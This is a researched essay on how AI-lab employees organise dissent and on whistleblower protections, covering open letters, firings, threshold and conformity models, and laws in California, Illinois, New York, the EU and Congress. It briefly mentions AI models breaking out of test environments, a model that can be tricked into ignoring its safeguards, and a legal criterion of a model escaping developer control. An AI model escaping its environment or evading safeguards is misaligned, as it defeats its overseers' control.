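Scarce skills give researchers leverage whether they leave or stay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are in extremely short supply and that pay packages for a few have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep such people. But this scarcity is hard to reconcile with the first premise of the argument for staying. If managers would pay almost anything to keep a researcher, losing that person would probably slow the company down. A researcher they could replace in a week with someone equally good has little bargaining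 power.

A threat to leave is stronger when employees make it together. Suppose that delaying a release would cost a company $100 million and losing any one researcher would cost it $10 million. The company would rather lose one researcher than delay, but losing twelve would cost $120 million, so the delay would be cheaper. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The employees had another employer to go to, and the board could meet their demand at once. But they wanted their chief executive back rather than a safety measure, so the episode is better evidence of their power than of how they would use it on safety.

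Employees who publicly explain why they are leaving put more pressure on the company than those who leave quietly, because recruits, customers and legislators hear the reason too. This pressure works best with a demand the company can meet. If an employee threatens to leave unless the AI race ends, managers have nothing they can concede.

A quiet departure puts no such pressure on managers and leaves the remaining critics with one fewer ally, which is the loss of voice that Hirschman expected. If four of a team's six sceptics take other jobs without explaining why, the two who remain look like eccentrics, and the company may replace the four with people who have no doubts. The damage is smaller if those who leave tell their colleagues why, or join an outside evaluator that still works with the company.

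### Dismissals, leaks and fear among colleagues

OpenAI fired three safety employees around the start of October 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for recruiting and had later asked the IT department to remove it.

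OpenAI said the three researchers it parted ways with had broken its rules on confidential material, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. An OpenAI research leader told staff that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

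Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and that everyone was "left guessing where the line is". This fear could spread even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know exactly what got three colleagues fired will avoid anything that resembles it, including useful conversations with outside experts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 led to a similar dispute. *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024) names him and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent some board members a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies, and had received a warning from the personnel department. He said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety that he had shared with three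 outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it had fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI replied that raising security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and disputed his description of its security.

These accounts of the memo conflict, but a company can have a genuine rule and still enforce it more strictly against critics. To tell whether that happened here, we would need to know what happened to uncritical employees who shared similar documents. A similar comparison would help in judging the case of a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in early 2026 after she opposed the release of AI erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

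Leaks can also hinder people who share the leaker's worries. In September 2026, The Information published an article about OpenAI designs that might make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source, and say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

Managers who fear leaks have a reason to tell fewer people. Suppose each person who sees a test report has a 1 percent chance of leaking it and a 5 percent chance of spotting a serious flaw in it. With 200 readers, a leak is 87 percent likely, and somebody will almost certainly spot the flaw. With 20 readers, a leak is only 18 percent likely, but the chance that somebody spots the flaw falls to 64 percent. The managers also choose who those 20 are, and they may prefer people who seldom object.

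### How we could tell whether insiders change decisions

In the best public example of influence from inside OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Lovely (2026) credits the employees in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. The employees also told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. But Curi notes that executives were adapting to a wider political backlash at the time, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the speed of its technological progress drove its policy positions.

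We know even less about decisions to train or release a model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources in November. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of that report, staff accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety. Some of those who stayed evidently thought they were losing the argument, but we can't tell how often they had persuaded management before.

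Good evidence of employees' influence would include a dated plan, an employee's objection, the revised plan and the reasons managers gave at the time. We would also need similar plans that nobody objected to, since companies change many plans anyway. The companies probably have much of this in release reviews and internal messages but publish very little of it. Lovely's account relies on Slack messages that outsiders would not normally see. An independent auditor could count formal objections to each release and report how many led to a change, without revealing technical details. Those figures might still exaggerate employees' influence, because people are more likely to object when they expect their manager to listen.

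## Why people speak up once others do

An employee who would never object alone may object once a few colleagues have. Objecting in a group is somewhat safer, because a manager can punish one critic more easily than fifty. Two groups with nearly identical opinions can therefore behave very differently, and many employees may be worried even at a company where no one speaks up.

### A crowd of one hundred

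In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will join. At that point, the person starts to see the benefits of joining as greater than the drawbacks.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number is the person's threshold, and it is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

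If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. Newspapers would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

More ordinary crowds can be just as sensitive. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and a share *r* has already joined, then *F*(*r*) will have joined at the next step. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four people end up rioting if the standard deviation is 12, but all of them do if it is 13.

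Strong feelings don't guarantee action either. If everyone in a group would act only after one other person did, nobody would start. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that such a group can be much keener to act, on average, than Granovetter's first crowd, in which everyone joins. They also found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the result less sensitive to small differences between groups, because someone who acts slightly early can prompt others who would otherwise have waited.

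A person's threshold depends on both how much they care and what they stand to lose. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to need more colleagues on strike before joining than tenured teachers would. An AI researcher with unvested equity and an employer-sponsored visa may likewise have a high threshold despite being very worried.

### How much one early dissenter can matter

In Granovetter's first crowd, the person with threshold 1 brings in 98 others, and the person with threshold 99 brings in nobody. If a second person with threshold 0 replaced the one with threshold 99, either person with threshold 0 could stay home and the other 99 people would still riot. The effect of one person's decision depends on everyone else's thresholds, which that person can't see.

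An employee who considers only the direct effect of her warning can therefore badly underestimate or overestimate its impact. Suppose a warning from one employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing a policy, and a joint statement by 100 employees has a 1 in 20 chance. If her warning would lead 99 colleagues to join her, its chance of changing the policy is fifty times her estimate. If another colleague was about to prompt the same joint statement, she adds almost nothing. Even a 10 percent chance that her warning is the one that leads the others to join raises her odds of changing the policy to about 6 in 1,000.

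She can improve this guess by asking colleagues she trusts how many others would have to sign before they would. Some may give an answer that doesn't fit the model, because a growing number of signatures can also discourage people from signing. Someone who sees 500 names on a letter may decide that one more isn't necessary.

### Opinions that people hide

Thresholds are hard to see partly because people conceal what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguished the position a person takes in public from their private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot. In his model, the value of taking a public position is

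*V* = *R* + *N*

where *R* is the value of the reputation it brings and *N* is the value of being true to oneself. *R* rises as more people take the same position in public, because they give one another company and support. *N* falls as the public position moves away from the private one.

Kuran's formula has no term for the political result because he assumed that one person's influence on it is too small to affect their choice. People in his model can therefore join a revolt without believing that their support will help it succeed.

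Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried employee's discomfort at staying silent is 30 points. Speaking up would damage her reputation by 80 points if nobody else has spoken, and by one point less for each colleague who has. She will speak once more than 50 colleagues have. If an alarming incident raises her discomfort to 60 points, she will speak once more than 20 have. One incident can lower this threshold for many people at once. Fortune (2026) reports that a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments prompted *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies.

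Kuran used preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise people and then look inevitable. In September 1977 a CIA study concluded that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran later applied the same idea to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989, arguing in *Now out of Never* that people who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

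The theory is hard to test because people's private opinions and thresholds are hidden until after the event. It is also easy to misuse, because a critic of an AI company can always claim that a silent majority agrees. An anonymous survey would be better evidence than the silence.

### What a single ally does

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how people respond when everyone around them is wrong. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how groups of seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Asch had told all but one student in each group to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 students who faced a united majority gave its wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

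The size of the majority soon stopped mattering. Errors rose from 3.6 percent with one opponent to 13.6 percent with two and 31.8 percent with three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. A single ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of their usual level, or about 9 percent. (FORRT's *Conformity*, a later summary, gives a bigger drop, from 32 to 5 percent.)

Even an ally who gave a wrong answer helped. When the majority chose a moderately wrong line and one dissenter chose an even worse one, errors also fell to 9 percent. Hearing anyone disagree seems to have made it easier for people to trust their own eyes. If the same holds at work, a colleague whose warning everyone finds exaggerated could still make it easier for others to voice milder doubts.

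Asch also found that when an ally switched to the majority after six rounds, subjects' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment. A colleague who resigns may therefore damage the remaining critics' confidence less than one who stays and takes back the criticism.

These students were judging the lengths of lines among strangers, with nothing at stake and the right answer in front of them. AI researchers have more to lose by dissenting, and their evidence is often ambiguous, so they have better reasons to defer to colleagues. In Asch's interviews, students expressed warmth towards their ally but denied that he was the reason they had resisted. Insiders who say they decided alone may also be wrong about how much others influenced them.

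### Knowing what the others know

Willing people can fail to act even when there are enough of them and they have talked to one another. Suppose four researchers want to criticise their company, but each will do so only if at least two of the others do. They have talked only in pairs. Ana and Chloe have each talked to Ben and to Dev.

Ana knows that she, Ben and Dev are willing to speak up, which is enough people. But she doesn't know what Chloe told Ben. If Chloe refused, Ben knows of only one willing colleague, Ana, and will keep quiet. Ana can't rule this out, so she keeps quiet too, and the same reasoning stops the others. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had met in one room, each would have heard the others agree and seen that everyone else heard it. Their willingness would then have been common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew about it, knew that the others knew, and so on.

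A public letter can create common knowledge among people who will never meet, because everyone who sees the signature count learns how many people agree and knows that others have seen the same number. Organisers also use the count to recruit. AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, written by a group of Amazon employees who want their company to introduce AI more responsibly, invites readers to join more than 1,000 colleagues.

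Signatories' names also matter because people may care who has signed as well as how many. In his model, Kuran gave more weight to a lieutenant in the capital than to a peasant in a remote region, and a chief scientist's name may persuade people whom a junior engineer's would not. Anonymous signatures still add to the count, but readers have to trust that the organisers checked them.

Organisers can also promise to publish a letter only if, say, 100 people sign, so that nobody has to go first. In Granovetter's second crowd, where only one person riots, all 100 would sign such a letter, because each is willing to act alongside 99 others.

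Choosing the required number of signatures takes some care. In this invented company, more people are willing to sign as that number rises, but not always enough to reach it.

| Published only if at least | Employees willing to sign | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 sign | 6 | No letter |
| 50 sign | 60 | A letter with 60 names |
| 100 sign | 90 | No letter |
| 200 sign | 260 | A letter with 260 names |

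If an attempt fails, someone still has a list of dissatisfied employees, so signers need to trust that person or use a system that reveals no names until enough people have joined. Researchers could also use this method to organize a strike, pledging to stop work on more capable models if enough of their peers at rival companies did the same.

### From Project Maven to "Right to Warn"

In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Their letter asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. It circulated inside the company and had more than 3,100 signatures when the New York Times reported on it that April. About 4,000 people, around 5 percent of the workforce, eventually signed, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

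The letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published in June 2024, had 13 signers. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, all of them from OpenAI, and nobody then employed at OpenAI signed by name. The signers asked AI companies to do four things:

1. Stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and stop threatening people's vested equity for such criticism.
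2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support "a culture of open criticism".
4. Not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, according to Axios. Their support could make the signers more credible but couldn't protect anyone's job. Because signing was so risky, thirteen signatures may be better evidence of strong concern than a much longer list would be if signing carried no risk.

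Public letters can gain signatures quickly. In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the total later reached nearly 1,000. Some later signers may have been waiting for others to sign first, though some may not have heard of the letter earlier.

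### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on its first day, 28 July 2026, and passed 1,200 the next day. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 at the start of August, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 in September. About 86 percent of the August total had signed by the end of the first day. If people were waiting for one another, they mostly did so before the list was public.

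A copy of the first day's list shows that 533 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count in which signers made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic employees may have been more worried, or may have felt safer signing because their chief executive did. The organisers could help separate these explanations by checking whether signatures at each company jumped after a senior colleague signed.

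Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the list mattered because once people at labs in China and the United States see that the others also want to slow down, "that's when coordination becomes possible".

Whether he is right depends on what each company wants. If every company would slow down as long as its rivals did, learning this about one another could be enough. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on while the other stops. The companies would then need a way to check and enforce an agreement, as well as common knowledge of everyone's fears. The signers asked for technical and governance tools, which could serve that purpose.

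### Is it still dissent if the boss signs?

Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was much safer than signing "Right to Warn". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. By September, according to Fortune, the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with their employer's public position, so in most cases signing was not risky dissent.

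Employees of Google and Meta had less reason to feel safe signing. Senior colleagues had signed, but Meta declined to comment on the statement and Google did not immediately respond, ABC7 reported. Across all the companies, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. Evidently some thought signing was risky, though they may have worried more about future employers or strangers online than about their managers.

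Signing a low-risk letter can also be a first step towards something riskier. Jacob Coxon signed in July and resigned from Anthropic with a much stronger warning in September. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired, also signed. Three people out of more than a thousand are too few to show that signing made anyone bolder, and all three already worked on or worried about these problems.

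Signing was also safer because the letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said many signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Joshua Achiam, who had objected to the 2024 letter, signed this one but hoped any new tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

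Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could easily destroy humanity, welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge would probably collapse or only might, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they began by promising better commutes. He wished the signers had said that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz liked that version but thought many people would not have signed if it had included the word "stop".

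Mild wording also makes the count harder to interpret. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that the world may soon want "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote beside his that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Each counts as one signature. The list therefore made it common knowledge that over a thousand insiders want the ability to slow down, but not that they agree with Klingner about slowing down. Organisers could avoid this by offering several statements of increasing strength and publishing a separate count for each.

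### The letter to bring back Sam Altman

The largest show of staff unity at an AI company was the letter in which OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless Sam Altman returned. It had more than 500 signatures when it became public on 20 November 2023, and about nine in ten employees had signed within a day.

The incentives here favoured signing. Investors had been preparing to buy OpenAI employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Senior managers had signed, and Altman looked increasingly likely to return, so employees who refused risked soon working for a chief executive they had declined to support.

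Once nine in ten colleagues have signed, the few holdouts stand out. Kuran's theory applies to them too, because people can hide doubts about a popular cause as well as support for an unpopular one. Ilya Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, but he signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the board's actions. He may well have changed his mind, but we can't tell from the letter how many of his colleagues would have supported it in a secret ballot.

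## What the law protects

An employee who goes to a regulator alone has to rely on the law for protection, without even the limited safety in numbers of signing a public letter with a thousand colleagues. Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report that somebody has broken a rule. These laws suit AI poorly, because AI companies can do many dangerous things legally.

### Dangerous but legal

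OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, forbids retaliation against employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that such a law handles badly. A company's own test shows that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks if users trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its staff think anyone could get round, and it misrepresents the test results in public. A creative prosecutor might find a crime to charge after a disaster, but an employee who warned an agency beforehand could not be sure of having reported a violation.

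Federal law has the same gap. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the Whistleblower Protection Act lets people report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but covers only government employees. Laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Railway workers, for example, can report hazardous conditions, but AI researchers have no equivalent protection.

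Protecting only reports of illegal conduct makes the law easier to apply, because a judge can decide whether a company broke a rule more easily than whether a new technology is dangerous. It also lets the company work out in advance what its employees may report. But the law can take years to catch up with a technology. When the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, it wasn't clear whether it was legal, and the US Supreme Court was still ruling on similar services in 2005.

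### Making a protected report in California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) advised the state's governor that whistleblower protections could bring out information that AI companies don't publish. The California Legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and since January 2026 it has let some employees report a danger even if nobody has broken the law.

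Those employees must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a few specialists on a safety team. Courts may have to decide who is covered. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified.

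Contractors don't qualify, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but amendments removed them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to be right. But the law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of the following:

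- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore excludes a danger to 40 people, and one that would kill hundreds of people in separate incidents. The institute adds that it also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large. The institute worries that employees who can't estimate the harm from a new kind of risk will say nothing.

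SB 53 protects employees who take their concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague covered by the law who has the authority to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would not have protected Coxon's posts on X even if his job had been covered.

If the company then punishes the employee, the dispute will usually be about its motive. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not "a contributing factor" in the punishment, but it need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even without the report.

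Suppose a researcher reports a danger in March and her company fires her in April for copying files to a personal laptop. Emails in which her manager complains about the report would probably satisfy the first requirement. The company might then show that it had fired other people for copying similar files. If it had only warned them, it would probably lose. This rule could make a large difference in cases like the recent dismissals at OpenAI, where the two sides disagree about the reason.

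A researcher who wins her case can recover damages, and the court can make the company pay her legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary order against the company while the case continues. When ruling on that request, the judge must consider whether the company's treatment of her would discourage colleagues from using their own rights. The state's fine for retaliation is a much weaker threat because it is capped at $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53's stricter rules begin, takes in $10,000 about every 11 minutes.

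SB 53 also requires these larger companies to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person monthly updates, and its directors and officers must see the reports and responses every quarter. This could make reporting less futile, since a report is harder to suppress once directors have seen it. However, an employee needs only an honest belief to use the channel, while the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could make a proper report and have no claim under SB 53 if managers worked out who had sent it and retaliated.

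SB 53's rules on safety frameworks may matter more to most staff. Large companies must publish a safety framework, and breaking it is now against the law. Employees in any job can report a violation under the general whistleblower law. So if a company promised eight weeks of safety testing in its framework and managers cut it to two, a software engineer can report them. If the company promised only "appropriate" testing, she may have nothing to report. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

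A report may achieve little even when the law protects the employee who makes it. The institute notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger doesn't involve a violation of the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. SB 53 therefore helps employees who fear retaliation more than those who think nobody will act on their report.

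### Illinois and New York

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The Act's whistleblower section takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's, covering the same kinds of employee and the same catastrophic risks. But it omits California's rules on the burden of proof, lawyers' fees and temporary court orders, and the Act creates no new right to sue.

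An employee in Illinois may be better protected by the state's older Whistleblower Act. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a practice they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. SB 315 also adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for disclosing a violation of the new AI law. Since the clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, an employee could argue that it covers telling a journalist. However, Illinois companies don't have to follow a published safety framework until 2028, so there will be fewer violations to disclose before then.

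New York's AI law also takes effect in January 2027, but it contains no whistleblower protections, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to a new state office, but an employee who did so would need another source of protection from their employer.

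Section 740 of New York's Labor Law would give AI lab employees quite a lot of protection. The present version dates from January 2022, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Expands Whistleblower Protections* (2022). It covers independent contractors and requires only a reasonable belief that a violation or a danger to the public exists, according to the Central New York Business Journal. Someone who sues can have a jury hear the case and, if successful, can receive compensation for future lost pay and punitive damages, which punish the employer, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*.

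New York protects some AI workers better than California does, even though it has no rule written specifically for them. Most people at frontier AI companies work in California, so New York's protections won't help them.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors, former staff, trainees and shareholders as well as employees. It also protects relatives who could face retaliation at work because of a report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI considers a serious weakness in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

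The Directive also puts more of the burden of proving motive on employers. To be protected, a person must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. If they show that they reported it and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove it had a different, justified reason.

In general, though, the Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, which leaves a smaller gap than California's older law because the EU AI Act makes more conduct illegal. The Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Directive also treats conduct as a breach if it complies with the letter of a rule but defeats the rule's purpose. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of the Act, and was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Since November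 2025, people have been able to report such breaches anonymously through an online channel run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The Directive even protects people who go to the press if they have told the authorities and received no proper response in time. They may go straight to the press if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if they have good reason to think the authorities would punish them or fail to deal with the breach. But these rights work through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher employed in San Francisco probably couldn't use them against an American employer.

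### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. According to Bullock and Arnold, it would protect an employee who reports that a company has failed to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect an employee who reports security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model. The employee could report to government officials or inside the company.

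The bill doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of people. Employees could not sign away their rights under it, so an agreement like the ones OpenAI used until 2024 could not prevent a protected report. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would bar companies from making employees agree in advance to settle disputes over these rights in private arbitration.

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Their amendment also covers contractors. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Washington Sun reported in December that Congress was still weighing which AI provisions to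 include, so the amendment had not become law. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

Sayidali and colleagues consider S.1792 the strongest of these proposals, but think all of them miss some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. They want Congress to borrow solutions from other federal whistleblower laws now instead of waiting for a catastrophe. Lawmakers wrote the main protections for finance only after the Enron scandal and the 2008 crisis, and later had to improve them.

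Bullock and Arnold found little opposition to the bill in 2025, but they take seriously the objection that a law with very broad protections could let a resentful employee give a company's technical secrets to a competitor. S.1792 addresses this by not protecting disclosures to the media or campaign groups. Because the bill requires a specific danger, it also probably wouldn't protect warnings about highly speculative future harms. Coxon's fear of where the AI race would lead might well be too speculative to qualify.

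I think the limit on who may receive a report is easier to defend than the objection about secrets suggests, because an official can check a warning privately before anyone else acts on it. This reduces the danger that one overconfident insider will do harm, but only if the official acts. Jeff Morris, the Commonwealth Bank whistleblower, got results only by going to the press. S.1792 would not protect an insider in his position for doing that. The EU's approach, which allows people to go public once the authorities have had a chance to act, seems better to me.

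### A contractor tells a journalist

Suppose a contractor tests models for a frontier AI company. She learns that managers skipped a test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. No law required the test, and the company hadn't promised it in its safety framework. She tells a journalist, and the company ends her contract.

| Law | Protects contractors? | Protects reports of legal dangers? | Protects telling a journalist? |
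| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's general law | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | Catastrophic risks only | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Catastrophic risks only | No |
| Illinois's Whistleblower Act | Only if they count as employees | Yes | Perhaps, for violations of SB 315 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| New York's Labor Law | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Directive | Yes | Only if they defeat a rule's purpose | Under some conditions |
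| US defence bill amendment (not law) | Yes | Yes | No |

California's SB 53 does not protect her, both because she is a contractor and because she went to a journalist. The general law does not protect her either, because it also requires a violation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court to treat her as an employee. Even then, SB 53 would not protect her, because she went to a journalist.

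Illinois's new clause about violations doesn't help her, because nobody violated anything. New York's Labor Law covers contractors and doesn't require the skipped test to have been illegal, but it protects reports to supervisors and public bodies, not newspapers. The defence bill amendment wouldn't protect her either.

She has the best chance of protection in the EU, where a company that skips a test for biological weapons may well have broken its duty to evaluate a powerful model. To be protected for going public, she would still have to show that she had already reported to the authorities or met one of the other conditions.

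If she had told a government official instead, she would have a good case in New York if she had first tried to raise the problem with the company or had a valid reason not to. The defence bill amendment would protect her too. In California she would still have no protection unless a court treated her as an employee. Her colleague on the safety team would be protected there if he made the same report and reasonably believed that skipping the test created a catastrophic risk.

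### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, prohibits using confidentiality agreements to stop people from telling it about possible violations of securities law. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but the SEC has no authority over dangerous AI models as such.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate the company's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get OpenAI's permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to any reward for doing so. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it tell current and former employees about their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to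 make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

The complaint avoided the problem that a danger may not break any law. The whistleblowers did not have to prove that any AI system was unsafe, because the alleged violation was in the contracts. A similar approach could become more useful now that Anthropic sells shares to the public. If a listed company told investors that it had completed a safety test, an employee who knew it hadn't might be able to report this to the SEC as a false statement, even if no law required the test.

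### Bans on retaliation and anonymous reports

Beri and Baker draw ten recommendations from their 30 cases for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies. One is to ban retaliation, ideally with officials who look for it instead of waiting for a complaint. Beri and Baker also recommend witness protection for people who face threats of violence, and suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers, who might otherwise have to leave the country.

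A ban on retaliation doesn't end it, since some US federal whistleblowers perceived reprisals in the 2010 survey despite their legal protection. We don't know how common reprisals would have been without the law. A ban can help an employee who never goes to court, if the company's lawyers advise managers not to fire that employee.

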